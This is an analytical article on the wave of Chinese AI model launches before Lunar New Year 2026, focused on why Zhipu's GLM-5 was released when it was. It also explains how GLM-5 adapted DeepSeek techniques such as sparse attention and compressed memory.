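# GLM-5 and China's Lunar New Year 2026 AI model launches

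## Background: DeepSeek's 2025 breakout, the holiday and the companies

In the weeks before the Lunar New Year of 17 February 2026, most of China's large AI developers released new models. Zhipu, a Beijing company that grew out of Tsinghua University, released its language model GLM-5 on 11–12 February. In the same week ByteDance, the owner of TikTok, released the video generator Seedance 2.0, and the Shanghai company MiniMax released M2.5, a model for coding and general office work. The industry was also waiting for a new model from DeepSeek, the Hangzhou company whose models had startled investors a year earlier, but DeepSeek did not release its next big model until April.

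People commonly make three claims about this launch season, which ran from late January to the New Year itself. The first is that the companies were racing to release their models before DeepSeek released its own. The second is that GLM-5 was a "DeepSeek moment", the press's term for a repeat of DeepSeek's sudden success in January 2025. The third is that the launches reshaped competition among Chinese developers. The first two make sense only in light of the events around the previous Lunar New Year, which fell on 29 January 2025.

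### DeepSeek's breakout

DeepSeek (2024) announced V3, a large language model, on 26 December 2024. A large language model is a program that reads and writes text in tokens, each roughly a short word or part of a longer one. V3's context window, the amount of text it could take into account at once, was 128,000 tokens, about the length of an ordinary novel.

DeepSeek's V3 has 671 billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, but it uses only 37 billion of them, about an eighteenth, on any one token. This makes it much cheaper to run than its full size suggests. V3 is a mixture-of-experts model, which means its layers contain many small sub-networks called "experts". For each token, a router picks 8 out of 256 experts, while some shared experts work on every token, according to *Assembly of Experts* (2025), a paper on combining DeepSeek's models.

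V3 was also cheap to train, and this became its most famous feature. The *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) put the cost at $5.576 million, based on 2.788 million GPU hours on Nvidia's H800 chips at an assumed rent of $2 an hour. DeepSeek noted that this excluded its earlier research and trial experiments. The figure therefore covers only the final training run, though it was often treated as the full cost of developing V3 in the excitement that followed.

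R1 followed on 20 January 2025. It is a reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering, and DeepSeek (2025) claimed that it performed on a par with o1, the reasoning model of the American company OpenAI. R1 was open-weight, so anyone could download its trained parameters and run them, and the licence let a start-up sell products built on R1 without paying DeepSeek. Developers who didn't want to run such a large model themselves could pay to connect their software to it through DeepSeek's API. DeepSeek charged $2.19 for a million tokens of R1's output. According to VentureBeat's *Open-source DeepSeek-R1 uses pure reinforcement learning to match OpenAI o1*, the same amount from o1 cost $60, about 27 times as much.

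DeepSeek released a free chatbot app, running on V3, on 10 January. On Monday 27 January it passed OpenAI's ChatGPT to become the top-rated free app in Apple's US store, according to Reuters' *Chinese AI startup DeepSeek overtakes ChatGPT on Apple App Store* (2025). The same day, investors sold technology shares around the world. Nvidia, which makes most of the chips that AI companies train on, fell by just under 17% and lost $593 billion of market value. This was the largest one-day loss of any company on Wall Street, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *DeepSeek sparks AI stock selloff; Nvidia posts record market-cap loss*. Nvidia had also set the previous record, about $279 billion, the September before, as The Edge Singapore noted. Investors reasoned that if a good model could cost so little, the world might need fewer chips and data centres, and less electricity, than share prices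 assumed.

By that Monday, the $5.576 million figure had been public and V3's parameters had been free to download for a month. The last days of January added R1 and a free app at the top of the American charts. It is hard to say how much each contributed to the shock, but either way, a model can break out weeks after its release.

DeepSeek's Chinese competitors reacted to R1 faster than Wall Street did. Two days after R1 appeared, ByteDance updated its flagship model and claimed that it beat o1 on AIME, a competition mathematics test. Alibaba, the e-commerce and cloud company, released Qwen 2.5-Max on 29 January, the first day of the New Year, when most Chinese people are off work. Baptista (2025), in *Alibaba releases AI model it claims surpasses DeepSeek-V3*, took the unusual timing as a sign of the pressure DeepSeek had put on companies at home. Alibaba's cloud unit announced that the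 new model outperformed V3, OpenAI's GPT-4o and Meta's largest Llama model "almost across the board", but did not claim that it beat R1, which had been released nine days earlier.

### Why companies launch before the holiday

Alibaba's date was unusual because it fell on the holiday itself, rather than just before it as was common. *DeepSeek isn't China's only new AI model* (Lim, 2025) lists several releases from January 2025. MiniMax published its open-weight MiniMax-01 models in the middle of the month, Tencent followed with a generator of 3D objects for video games, and on 27 January Alibaba released Qwen2.5-VL, which could read images and operate a phone. In one video, Qwen2.5-VL opened the Booking.com app and booked a flight from Chongqing to Beijing. This is a small example of an agent, a model that uses tools to carry out a task in many steps.

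Two analysts tied the run of releases to China's rivalry with the United States. Ray Wang of Constellation Research called it "psyops", a reply to Stargate, the $500 billion American data-centre plan that President Trump had presented the week before. Deepika Giri of the research firm IDC said it was hard to tell whether the companies had timed the releases for the New Year, but that Stargate and the new American presidency meant China needed to reinforce its position. That explanation does not fit MiniMax-01 well, since the model came out before Trump presented Stargate.

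Companies also have reasons to launch just before the Lunar New Year that are unrelated to DeepSeek. The country stops work for at least a week, so a team that misses the date has to wait until everyone is back. *Chinese AI Rings in the Year of the Horse* (2026), a round-up of the season by the newsletter ChinaTalk, likened the New Year to a product-launch deadline, because a strong release just before it gets press attention while "the whole country is at home scrolling on social media". The newsletter added that regulators also timed new rules and penalties for when attention was highest.

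Companies can also expect sales if they get a product on stage at the state broadcaster's New Year's Eve gala, a long variety programme that families watch together. At the 2026 gala, humanoid robots from four makers, including Unitree, performed sketches, backflips and kung fu. According to ChinaTalk, searches for robots on the shopping site JD.com rose 300% from the month before, orders rose 150%, and the robots from the show sold out within minutes.

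Families give cash in red envelopes at the Lunar New Year. In the mid-2010s, Tencent's WeChat and Alibaba's affiliate Alipay adapted the custom, giving away money in digital envelopes as they competed for users of their payment services. Companies hope that people who open an app for the money will keep using it after the holiday. In 2026, Alibaba, Tencent and Baidu tried the same method with their chatbots.

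### Zhipu

Researchers from Tsinghua University founded Zhipu in 2019. One of the founders, the computer scientist Li Juanzi, had set up the university's Knowledge Engineering Group in 2001, according to Tech Buzz China's *LI Juanzi (李娟子)* (2026). Zhipu has kept its ties to the university, and *GLM-4.5* (2025), the paper on the company's main model of that summer, names both institutions. Like DeepSeek's V3, GLM-4.5 was an open-weight mixture of experts, but it was about half the size, with 355 billion parameters, 32 billion of them active.

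Zhipu AI's official name is Knowledge Atlas Technology, and it markets itself abroad as Z.ai, according to Qi in *China's Zhipu AI launches US$560 million share sale*.

Zhipu has long made most of its money by installing models on its clients' own machines and customising them for tasks such as monitoring a city's bus traffic and estimating when the next bus will arrive. Its clients are mainly Chinese institutions. Many state-owned enterprises prefer a customised system to a public cloud service, and The Edge Singapore reported that Zhipu's backers, who include Alibaba, Tencent and several local government funds, had helped it win such contracts. These installations brought in 84.5% of Zhipu's revenue in 2024 and, according to Knowledge Atlas Technology's *Annual Results Announcement for the Year Ended 31 December 2025*, 73.7% in 2025. The rest came from cloud services, mostly models that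 developers call through the API.

The cloud business was growing faster, though, and Zhipu aimed it at programmers. In 2025 it launched the GLM Coding Plan, a subscription for using its models in coding tools, which later reached more than 242,000 paying developers. On 22 December 2025 it released GLM-4.7, introduced on the *GLM-4.7* model card as "your new coding partner".

The card also listed test results. On SWE-bench Verified, which asks a model to fix real bugs in software projects, GLM-4.7 solved 73.8% of the problems, up from 68.0% for the previous version. DeepSeek's V3.2 scored 73.1%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5, from the American company Anthropic, scored 77.2%. On Terminal Bench 2.0, which sets tasks in a computer's command line, GLM-4.7 scored 41.0%, up from 24.5% for the previous version but behind DeepSeek's 46.4%. On these tests, Zhipu went into 2026 roughly level with DeepSeek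 at coding.

ChinaTalk called this "a complete pivot to coding", which is a fair description of the marketing. Revenue had not yet shifted to coding, and GLM-4.7 came out nine days before the end of the year, too late to have much effect on the 2025 accounts.

On 8 January 2026 Zhipu listed its shares in Hong Kong under the code 2513, raising about HK$4.35 billion (US$560 million). Its lawyers at Linklaters (2026) described this as the first public offering anywhere by a developer of large AI models. More than two-thirds of the money came from eleven cornerstone investors, large buyers who commit before a sale opens to the public. The issue price valued the company at US$6.6 billion. Around the time of the listing, Zhipu's Tang Jie said that GLM-4.7 had brought the company into line with the leading international models, as China Daily (2026) reported. According to the model card, that was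 true on some tests but not others.

### The other companies

MiniMax listed in Hong Kong in the same month and raised slightly more, HK$4.8 billion (US$620 million). In a Reuters survey on 14 February 2026, Baptista described Zhipu and MiniMax as two of China's "AI tigers", the start-ups with the best chance against American competitors. MiniMax has a background in consumer apps. It runs the video generator Hailuo AI and Talkie, an app where people chat with fictional characters.

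ByteDance is far larger than either. It owns TikTok, its Chinese sister app Douyin, and Doubao, which had more weekly users than any other chatbot app in China in December 2025. It also sells TRAE, a coding environment with ByteDance's own models built in.

Alibaba develops the Qwen models, many of them open-weight, and claimed in May 2024 that more than 90,000 corporate clients had adopted them. It promotes its Qwen app as a way to shop, with the model placing the orders. Alibaba and Tencent are both investors in Zhipu and MiniMax, so they stand to gain when these smaller competitors do well.

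Moonshot AI makes the chatbot Kimi. It first stood out for long context windows, offering 200,000 tokens or more when most competing models handled fewer than 32,000, according to *An Automated Survey of Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2023), which was compiled by machine and later updated. The company released Kimi K2.5, a trillion-parameter model that works with images as well as text, on 26 January 2026, early in the launch season.

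DeepSeek spent the year after its breakout improving its existing models. It released a stronger V3 in March 2025, a version for mathematical proofs in May, and V3.2 by the end of the year. As the 2026 holiday approached, it had not released V4 or the R2 that investors had been waiting for.

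## What the release dates show about the race with DeepSeek

The idea that V4 would come out around the holiday goes back to one news report. On Friday 9 January 2026, The Information, an American technology news site, reported that DeepSeek expected to release V4 "in the coming weeks" and that it would be strong at coding. Its sources were two people with direct knowledge of the plan. CGTN's *DeepSeek to launch coding-focused AI model, the Information reports* (2026), published the next day, put the launch in mid-February. Digital Today, a South Korean news site, added that the schedule could change, but most later coverage left this out.

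On 30 January, TrendForce's *ByteDance, Alibaba, DeepSeek Reportedly Ready February Model Launches, Fueling China's AI Race* (2026) repeated a rumour from the Chinese site ijiwei that ByteDance and Alibaba were preparing new flagship models for around the New Year. It also mentioned a new name in DeepSeek's public code, "MODEL1", which many people took as groundwork for V4. According to The Decoder's *Chinese AI companies rush to ship new models before Lunar New Year*, the South China Morning Post reported that Zhipu and MiniMax would update their main models within two weeks. The newspaper expected Zhipu to release GLM-5 and MiniMax to release M2.2. One of its sources also said that DeepSeek was planning only a smaller update, because training of its next big model was running late.

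Before most of the releases, readers of the trade press could expect new models from Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba, and had some reason to doubt that DeepSeek would release V4 in the same period.

Then, on 6 February, a model called Pony Alpha, with no named developer, appeared on OpenRouter, a marketplace where programmers can try models from many companies. It turned out to be GLM-5. Hugging Face's *GLM-5* (2026) gives that date, while a CGTN commentary (2026) gives 8 February. The table below covers the period from The Information's report to Lunar New Year's Day.

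| Date in 2026 | Event | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 9 January | The Information reports that DeepSeek plans to release V4 within weeks | The Information |
| 26 January | Moonshot AI releases Kimi K2.5 | ChinaTalk |
| 30 January | TrendForce passes on the rumour about ByteDance and Alibaba | TrendForce |
| After 26 January | The South China Morning Post reports that Zhipu and MiniMax will release within two weeks | The Decoder |
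| 6 February | Pony Alpha appears on OpenRouter | Hugging Face |
| 11–12 February | Zhipu releases GLM-5 | Reuters, ChinaTalk |
| 11–12 February | MiniMax releases M2.5 | Reuters, ChinaTalk |
| 12 February | ByteDance releases Seedance 2.0 | Baptista |
| 13–14 February | ByteDance releases Doubao 2.0 | ChinaTalk, Baptista |
| 16 February, New Year's Eve | Alibaba releases Qwen 3.5, and its financial affiliate Ant Group releases Ling-2.5-1T | ChinaTalk |
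| 17 February, New Year's Day | DeepSeek has still not released V4 | ChinaTalk |

The release date of Seedance 2.0 is slightly unclear. Reuters wrote on 11 February that ByteDance had released it the week before, but Bloomberg said in the same week that it was still in testing. ByteDance probably let some people try it first and formally released it on 12 February.

### Why GLM-5 has two release dates

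Some sources say Zhipu released GLM-5 on Wednesday 11 February, and others say Thursday 12 February. Both dates are defensible because the release took place in two steps.

Wallstreetcn's *KNOWLEDGE ATLAS released the new generation flagship model GLM-5* (2026) reports that the model was available on Zhipu's chat site on Wednesday the 11th. Reuters' *Chinese AI startup Zhipu releases new flagship model GLM-5* (2026), an early version of the agency's story, relied on Chinese media for the news. One newspaper's copy of the Reuters story is timed 19:55 in India, or 22:25 in Beijing, so the model was out by late that evening. CGTN also puts the release late on the 11th.

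Zhipu formally announced GLM-5 on Thursday, 12 February, in a post on Weibo, a Chinese social network. The post said anyone could download the trained parameters "starting today", according to GMT8 Press' *Wisepilot open-sourced GLM-5, confirming its previous anonymous appearance on OpenRouter* (2026), where "Wisepilot" is a mistranslation of Zhipu. Caixin's *Zhipu AI Launches New Model Better at Coding, Learning* (2026) also says the company "officially" released the model on Thursday, and *New Released*, Zhipu's own list of its models, gives the same date.

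Time zones add to the confusion. The programmer Willison (2026) had already tried GLM-5 when he blogged about it at 6:56 pm on 11 February. If his blog uses London or Californian time, it was already 12 February in Beijing. SemiAnalysis, a research firm that covers AI chips, notes that Zhipu created the download page for GLM-5 on 11 February. But Zhipu may have created the page before the release, since it created the page for the next version, GLM-5.1, four days before releasing that model.

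M2.5 has the same two dates, perhaps for a similar reason. Reuters reported that MiniMax put the model on its overseas agent website on Wednesday evening, while ChinaTalk gives Thursday. The difference hardly matters to the question of a race with DeepSeek, since both models came out five or six days before the New Year.

### Why the companies released when they did

The companies may have chosen these dates to get ahead of DeepSeek, or to reach people at home over the holiday. Zhipu and MiniMax, which had just listed their shares, may have wanted to please investors. The models may simply have been ready, or somebody may have coordinated the dates.

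Zhipu's executives did not explain the timing of the launch in the statements that bear most directly on it. TMTPost's *Zhipu AI Targets Global Leadership in 2026, Plans GLM-5 Launch* (2026) reports that the founder and chief scientist, Tang Jie, wrote in a letter to staff on 8 January that the company would soon release GLM-5. Tang discussed scaling up the model and handling more complex work, but not the holiday or DeepSeek. The Weibo post of 12 February covers the chips that GLM-5 runs on, its licence and which subscribers would get it first. In the *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* (2026), management gives reasons for concentrating on coding but none for choosing February. Management does say that what matters is who can keep bringing better models to market "at a faster pace", but that would apply to any month.

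#### Getting ahead of DeepSeek

The press's favourite explanation for the release dates was that companies wanted to launch before DeepSeek. According to *ByteDance, Zhipu jolt China's AI model race ahead of New Year*, a Bloomberg story in The Star, start-ups and large companies were "rushing out products to preempt" DeepSeek's expected release. Baptista, writing for Reuters, thought that DeepSeek's rivals hoped to draw attention away from it, or at least to avoid being caught off guard at the New Year again. *DeepSeek Didn't Show Up* (2026), a post in the newsletter Recode China AI, argued that the timing "wasn't coincidental" and that with V4 rumoured, no developer could risk doing nothing. None of the three pieces quotes anyone at the companies saying so.

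Tang promised GLM-5 in his letter the day before The Information published its report on V4, which makes it less likely that the companies were trying to beat V4. If they were, one would expect them to have set their dates, or brought them forward, after hearing about DeepSeek's plan. The explanation is still possible, because Tang said only "soon" and people in the industry may have heard about V4 before journalists did. They could also have guessed, since a launch around the New Year would follow the pattern of R1, as Lyall pointed out in *DeepSeek readies V4 model as Chinese AI challenger targets coding supremacy*.

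GLM-5 came out only about five weeks after The Information's report. It has more than twice as many parameters as the model before it, so Zhipu could hardly have planned, trained and tested it from scratch in that time. But the company could have cut short the final testing, or skipped a last round of improvements, to bring the release forward by a week or two.

The companies released their models even after the South China Morning Post's source had said that DeepSeek was planning only a smaller update, though one would also expect the hurry to ease once V4 looked late. But DeepSeek then revived the rumours about V4 by expanding its chatbot's context window to a million tokens in the same week as GLM-5's release, so its competitors had reason to stay nervous.

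MiniMax seems to have changed its plans at some point, since the South China Morning Post expected M2.2 and the company released M2.5. Recode China AI guessed that MiniMax timed the model to respond to competitors, possibly to DeepSeek's V4 in particular. But the different version number is not evidence that the release date changed, because MiniMax may have renamed the same model, or the newspaper's source may have had the number wrong.

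#### Catching the holiday audience

If ChinaTalk is right that companies treat the Lunar New Year as a deadline, releases should cluster before the holiday every year, whether or not anyone expects a DeepSeek release.

MiniMax, Tencent and Alibaba also released models in the two weeks or so before the 2025 holiday, when there was no earlier DeepSeek breakout to repeat. Lim listed the models the day after Nvidia's shares fell, so the companies must have been preparing them before DeepSeek's breakout.

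The comparison is limited because it covers only one year, and that year's models were mixed, with fewer flagships than in 2026. DeepSeek's V3 had also been public since December 2024, so its Chinese competitors already knew it was a serious company. Recode China AI described the usual pattern as the opposite of ChinaTalk's, with Chinese companies normally spending the weeks before the holiday reviewing the year and letting employees rest. The 2025 releases suggest that this pattern was already out of date for AI developers.

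The holiday also explains the timing of some launches better than others. Doubao and Seedance 2.0 are for the general public, and people with a week off might well try a new chatbot or video generator. GLM-5 is for programmers, so families on holiday are not an obvious market for it. Zhipu also hoped to find many of those programmers abroad, where the Lunar New Year is an ordinary week. A launch before the break would still bring Zhipu attention from the Chinese press.

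Companies may also have chosen the holiday because of DeepSeek's success with R1 during the previous Spring Festival. The Star reported that ByteDance, Alibaba and Tencent were hoping to replicate that success. The World Internet Conference, an organisation based in Beijing, similarly described the companies as "angling for the next game-changing DeepSeek moment". A company could want to copy DeepSeek's 2025 timing even if it knew that V4 was months away. News stories tended to conflate this motive with pre-empting V4, which would make sense only if a company believed DeepSeek was about to release it.

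#### Pleasing investors

After listing in January, Zhipu and MiniMax had new shareholders to impress. Tang promised GLM-5 on Zhipu's first day of trading, when its shares closed up 13.17%, as TMTPost reported. In the week of the release, JPMorgan began covering the company, and that Friday a regulatory filing showed that Zhipu was planning a second listing in Shanghai. A strong new model would have been useful to Zhipu on all three occasions.

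The wish to support newly listed shares can't explain the whole cluster of releases. Alibaba had been listed for years, and ByteDance and Ant Group had no newly listed shares to support. Moonshot wasn't listed either, but Recode China AI reported that it was seeking funding at a $10 billion valuation, so it too had investors in mind. AI developers are nearly always raising money or reporting to investors. That gives them a good reason to release a model as soon as possible, but it doesn't explain why they would choose mid-February over early March.

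#### Releasing when ready

Zhipu may have released GLM-5 before the New Year only because the model was finished then. If so, the release should fit the company's normal pace. *New Released* makes this easy to check for the main GLM models.

| Model | Release date | Days since the previous one |
|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.6 | 30 September 2025 | – |
| GLM-4.7 | 22 December 2025 | 83 |
| GLM-5 | 12 February 2026 | 52 |
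| GLM-5.1 | 7 April 2026 | 54 |
| GLM-5.2 | 16 June 2026 | 70 |
| GLM-5.3 | 18 August 2026 | 63 |

The wait for GLM-5 was the shortest of the five, as one would expect if Zhipu hurried. With an average gap of about 64 days, the model would have come out on 24 February, a week after Lunar New Year's Day. But the wait for GLM-5.1 was only two days longer, and that model came out in April, well after the holiday. The dates are therefore consistent with Zhipu bringing GLM-5 forward by a week or two, but they give little reason to think it did.

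Zhipu seems to have planned for the holiday. According to Hugging Face, it announced in advance that GLM-5 would come out around the Spring Festival, which was one of the clues that led people to identify Pony Alpha as GLM-5. A company can pick a date and then make sure the model is ready for it, so the timing could reflect both the holiday and the model's readiness.

#### Coordination

CGTN, the international arm of China's state broadcaster, contrasted DeepSeek's "lone brave soul" moment of 2025 with the "coordinated advances" of 2026 and compared the companies to a group army. Some analysts had also suspected coordination before the 2025 holiday.

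The release dates look much more like competition than coordination. If someone had planned them to get the most attention, the companies would probably have taken turns. But Zhipu and MiniMax released competing coding models on the same evening, and Alibaba and Ant Group both chose New Year's Eve. GLM-5 also took the top place among open-weight models on the testing site Artificial Analysis from Kimi K2.5, which Moonshot had released less than three weeks before. The releases could have been grouped deliberately as a show of national strength, but CGTN offered no evidence of an instruction or an agreement. It seems to have meant only that Chinese companies were advancing in several fields at once.

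### How likely the cluster was by chance

Chinese developers release models so often that almost any two-week period would include a few. A rough estimate of how many would be useful.

Zhipu's *Interim Results Announcement for the Six Months Ended June 30, 2026* counts six versions of the company's main model in about 11 months. The first and last were released 322 days apart, according to the table above, so the average gap was 64.4 days. If Zhipu kept to this pace and ignored the calendar, the chance of a release in any given 14-day window would be 14 ÷ 64.4, or about 22%. GLM-5's release in the two weeks before the New Year is therefore not remarkable on its own.

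Any conclusion about the cluster depends on assumptions about the other companies. The assumptions here are that eight developers (Zhipu, MiniMax, Moonshot, ByteDance, Alibaba, Tencent, Baidu and DeepSeek) each release a main language model as often as Zhipu does, and that they choose their dates independently. Four of the eight, Zhipu, MiniMax, ByteDance and Alibaba, released one in the 14 days from 3 to 16 February. Ant Group is excluded because adding a company for having released something that fortnight would bias the result.

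By chance, one would expect 8 × 0.217, or about 1.7 companies. The probability of four or more comes from the binomial formula, which adds up the chances of exactly four, five, six, seven and eight:

P(4 or more) = Σ C(8, k) × 0.217^k × 0.783^(8−k), for k = 4 to 8, ≈ 0.07

Here C(8, k) is the number of ways to pick k companies out of eight. The answer is about 7%, though it changes a good deal with the assumptions.

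| Assumptions | Releases to explain | Probability by chance |
|---|---|---|
| Eight companies, one release every 64 days, 14-day window | 4 or more | 7% |
| The same, but one release every 45 days | 4 or more | 21% |
| The same as the first row, without Tencent and Baidu | 4 or more out of 6 | 2% |
| Eight companies, 22-day window that takes in Kimi K2.5 | 5 or more | 10% |

The release rate is the weakest assumption because it comes from Zhipu alone. The answer also depends on what counts as a release. *New Released* includes Zhipu's smaller models for speech, images and reading scanned text, and has eight entries between 8 December and 12 February. About four out of five 14-day windows in that period contain at least one of them. Baptista's survey of the season was similarly broad. Besides the big names, it included a compressed Tencent model for phones, a desktop assistant from NetEase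 Youdao, a new version of iFlytek's Spark trained on Chinese chips, and a robot model from a start-up called Dexmal. One could probably compile a fairly long list for most fortnights of the year, so the length of this one may make the season look more unusual than it was.

In the same few weeks, Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4.6, OpenAI released GPT-5.3 Codex and Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro, as Recode China AI noted. These American companies had no Lunar New Year holiday to work around, so some of the crowding may just reflect how fast the whole industry was moving.

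Chance alone could therefore explain the timing, though it isn't the most likely explanation. There is stronger evidence that companies had the New Year in mind, because Zhipu had announced its release window in advance, and the rumour that ByteDance and Alibaba would launch models around the holiday was circulating two weeks before they released anything in the table.

This evidence can't settle why the date mattered to the companies. The Information's date for V4 was the New Year itself, so a company trying to beat DeepSeek and one trying to release before the holiday would have released in the same week. An internal schedule that a company changed after 9 January could help distinguish the two motives, as could a year with the holiday but without the wait for DeepSeek. January 2025 comes closest to such a year, and several companies released before the holiday then too. The holiday is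 therefore the safer explanation for the cluster as a whole, though it is quite possible that the rumours about V4 made some of the companies hurry.

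## How GLM-5 was built, and what it took from DeepSeek

On Lunar New Year's Day, less than a week after the release, Zhipu published a technical report on the model, *GLM-5: from Vibe Coding to Agentic Engineering* (2026). In vibe coding, a person tells a model what code to write. Zhipu uses "agentic engineering" for what it thinks should come next, where the model plans the software, writes it and corrects it over many steps. To choose each step, the model needs a long and growing record of files, commands and error messages. Language models need a lot of computation to process long texts, and Zhipu reduced that computation mainly with a method that DeepSeek had published the previous autumn.

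### Size and training data

GLM-5 is a mixture-of-experts model with 744 billion parameters, of which 40 billion are active for each token. Like DeepSeek's V3, it has 256 experts in most of its layers and uses eight of them for each token, plus one shared expert. GLM-4.5 had 160 experts per layer and less than half as many parameters.

The new model is larger but has fewer layers, about 80 instead of 93. (Zhipu's 80 seems to be rounded, since SemiAnalysis found 78 layers in the published configuration file, plus one for predicting later tokens.) The experts are spread across many chips, so at every layer the system has to send each token to the chips that hold its experts and collect the results. Fewer layers mean less of this traffic.

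Zhipu trained GLM-5 on 28.5 trillion tokens, up from 23 trillion for GLM-4.5. Training compute grows roughly with the number of active parameters times the number of tokens, so GLM-5 took about one and a half times as much as GLM-4.5. Most of the training used short texts, and Zhipu lengthened them in steps.

| Stage | Longest text (tokens) | Training tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Pre-training | 4,000 | 27 trillion |
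| Mid-training, step 1 | 32,000 | 1 trillion |
| Mid-training, step 2 | 128,000 | 500 billion |
| Mid-training, step 3 | 200,000 | 50 billion |

Extending the context window to 200,000 tokens used less than 0.2% of the training tokens. According to the technical report, this step also improved the model's performance on texts shorter than 128,000 tokens.

Zhipu chose much of the data with programming in mind. It collected about 10 million pairs, each matching a reported software problem with the code change a programmer proposed in response, along with the files involved. After filtering, these came to about 160 billion tokens. In the later steps, Zhipu also used more long documents and more artificial records of agents at work.

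### A compressed memory, also from DeepSeek

When a language model writes a token, its attention layers weigh each earlier token by its relevance. To do this, the model stores a set of numbers for every earlier token in every layer, which takes up a lot of memory for long texts. In 2024 DeepSeek published a way of compressing these numbers, called multi-head latent attention (MLA). GLM-5's version stores 576 numbers per token in each layer, while the older method Zhipu compared it with needs 2,048.

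MLA did not work well for Zhipu at first. On BBH, a set of difficult reasoning questions, a test model with MLA scored 48.9, against 53.3 with the older method. Zhipu traced the problem to Muon, the procedure it uses to adjust parameters during training. Each attention layer has many "heads" that compare tokens in different ways, and Muon was adjusting the parameters of all the heads together. When Zhipu applied Muon to each head separately, the score rose to 51.8.

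Zhipu also cut the number of attention heads by a third and made each one wider, which reduces the computation needed to generate each token. DeepSeek had chosen its number of heads to suit Nvidia's H800 chip, and Zhipu considered that number wrong for other hardware.

A third borrowed technique speeds up text generation. The model predicts several tokens ahead, checks the predictions together, and keeps the correct ones. DeepSeek had trained V3 with one extra layer for this. Zhipu trained three extra layers that share the same parameters, so they take up no more memory than one. With four prediction steps on Zhipu's private test prompts, GLM-5 produced 2.76 usable tokens at a time, compared with 2.55 for DeepSeek's V3.2.

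### How DeepSeek Sparse Attention works

Standard, or "dense", attention compares each token with every token before it, so doubling the length of a text roughly quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek Sparse Attention (DSA) runs full attention on only a few of the earlier tokens.

It first has to find the right ones. A small extra component in each layer, the lightning indexer, gives every earlier token a score. DeepSeek's paper *DeepSeek-V3.2* (2025) defines the score as:

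I(t, s) = Σⱼ w(t, j) × ReLU( q(t, j) · k(s) )

Here t is the current token and s is an earlier one. The vector k(s) briefly describes the earlier token, and q(t, j) describes what would be relevant to the current one. Their dot product is large when the two match. ReLU replaces negative results with zero. The indexer makes several of these comparisons in parallel (32 in GLM-5), numbered by j, and adds them up with the weights w(t, j), which depend on the current token.

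The model then keeps the 2,048 earlier tokens with the highest scores and runs full attention only on those. It makes a new selection for every token it processes, so it can skip a passage for a long time and still use it later. A sliding window, a simpler way to reduce computation, keeps only the most recent tokens, so the model can't attend to a passage once it has left the window.

At the end of a text of 128K (131,072) tokens, the model keeps 1 token in 64. The reduction over the whole text is smaller because earlier tokens have fewer others before them. In each layer, dense attention compares about 8.6 billion pairs of tokens, and the sparse version compares about 266 million, or roughly 1 in 32.

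#### Why the saving is much smaller than that

Zhipu reports that DSA reduces the computing for attention on long texts by a factor of only 1.5 to 2. The main reason is that the indexer has to score all the earlier tokens to find the best 2,048, so it still goes through all 8.6 billion pairs. Its comparisons are simpler, and *IndexCache* (Bai, Dong and colleagues, 2026) describes them as needing about a tenth of the computing of those in the main attention. In theory, that would still reduce the total computing for attention by a factor of seven or eight.

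In practice the indexer takes more time than this suggests. Bai and colleagues at Tsinghua and Zhipu, including Tang Jie and Li Juanzi, timed a 30-billion-parameter model with DSA. They then removed three-quarters of its indexers and had those layers reuse the selection from an earlier layer. The time saved can be used to estimate how long the full set of indexers took, assuming the saving came entirely from the removed ones.

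| Length of prompt | Time to read it with DSA | Time with a quarter of the indexers | Share of time spent on indexers (calculated) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10K tokens | 0.57 s | 0.45 s | 28% |
| 60K tokens | 3.38 s | 2.59 s | 31% |
| 120K tokens | 8.57 s | 5.66 s | 45% |
| 200K tokens | 19.5 s | 10.7 s | 60% |

The researchers also tried removing half of the indexers, and those timings give almost the same shares for the three longer prompts. Removing three-quarters of the indexers from GLM-5 itself made it at least 1.3 times faster beyond 100K tokens, so by the same calculation they had been taking at least 30% of the time.

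DSA also doesn't reduce the computation in the rest of the model, such as the experts. If attention accounted for 60% of the computation needed to read a text, eliminating it would cut the total by a factor of only 2.5. This may matter for Zhipu's figure too, because the company also describes the saving as handling 128K tokens "at half the GPU cost", which seems to refer to the whole model.

### Converting GLM-5 to sparse attention

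Zhipu trained GLM-5 with dense attention until the end of mid-training, then converted it to sparse attention using DeepSeek's two-stage recipe. In the first stage, a warm-up of 1,000 steps, Zhipu trained only the indexer, teaching it to imitate dense attention. For each token, the training procedure added up the attention that all the heads paid to each earlier token, and penalised the indexer when its scores were distributed differently across those tokens. In the second stage, Zhipu switched on the selection of 2,048 tokens and trained the whole model to work with it.

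The two companies' warm-ups were about the same size, 2.1 billion tokens for DeepSeek and 2.8 billion for Zhipu. In the second stage, DeepSeek used 943.7 billion tokens, about 47 times as many as Zhipu's 20 billion. Zhipu found that 20 billion was enough but did not explain why. DeepSeek may have trained for longer than the conversion required.

An experiment with a smaller model, GLM-4.7-Flash, suggests that the warm-up alone preserves much of the model's performance on long texts. On RULER, a test of finding and using information in long texts, the original model scored 79.21 at 128K tokens. The adapted model scored 71.35 after the warm-up and came within 0.35 points of the original after a second training stage of 150 billion tokens.

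For GLM-5, Zhipu compared the dense and sparse versions on four tests with texts of 128K tokens.

| Test | Dense attention | DSA |
|---|---|---|
| Finding several hidden facts (MQ-NIAH) | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| Finding several values for one item (MV-NIAH) | 95.5 | 97.0 |
| Questions about a passage (SQuAD) | 79.7 | 86.0 |
| Questions that combine several passages (HotpotQA) | 66.3 | 63.0 |

DSA did as well or better on three tests and lost 3.3 points on HotpotQA. Zhipu then trained both versions on the same example answers, and they scored about the same. So the conversion caused little or no loss of accuracy overall. But Zhipu overstates this when it calls DSA "lossless by construction", because the method skips most of a long text at each step. If the indexer leaves out an important token, the attention in that layer can't use it.

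Zhipu also tested kinds of attention that need less compute, including sliding windows, on an older 9-billion-parameter model. At 128K tokens, they lost 5.7 to 30.4 points on RULER, even though half the layers kept full attention. This makes DSA look like a good choice, but the comparison is not exact because Zhipu tested DSA on a different model.

### From examples to reinforcement learning

After this, the model could continue a text but was not yet a good assistant. Zhipu first trained it on examples of good conversations, reasoning and agent work. Some agent examples contained mistakes, which Zhipu left in so the model could learn to recover from them. It excluded the mistaken parts from the training signal so the model would not learn to repeat them.

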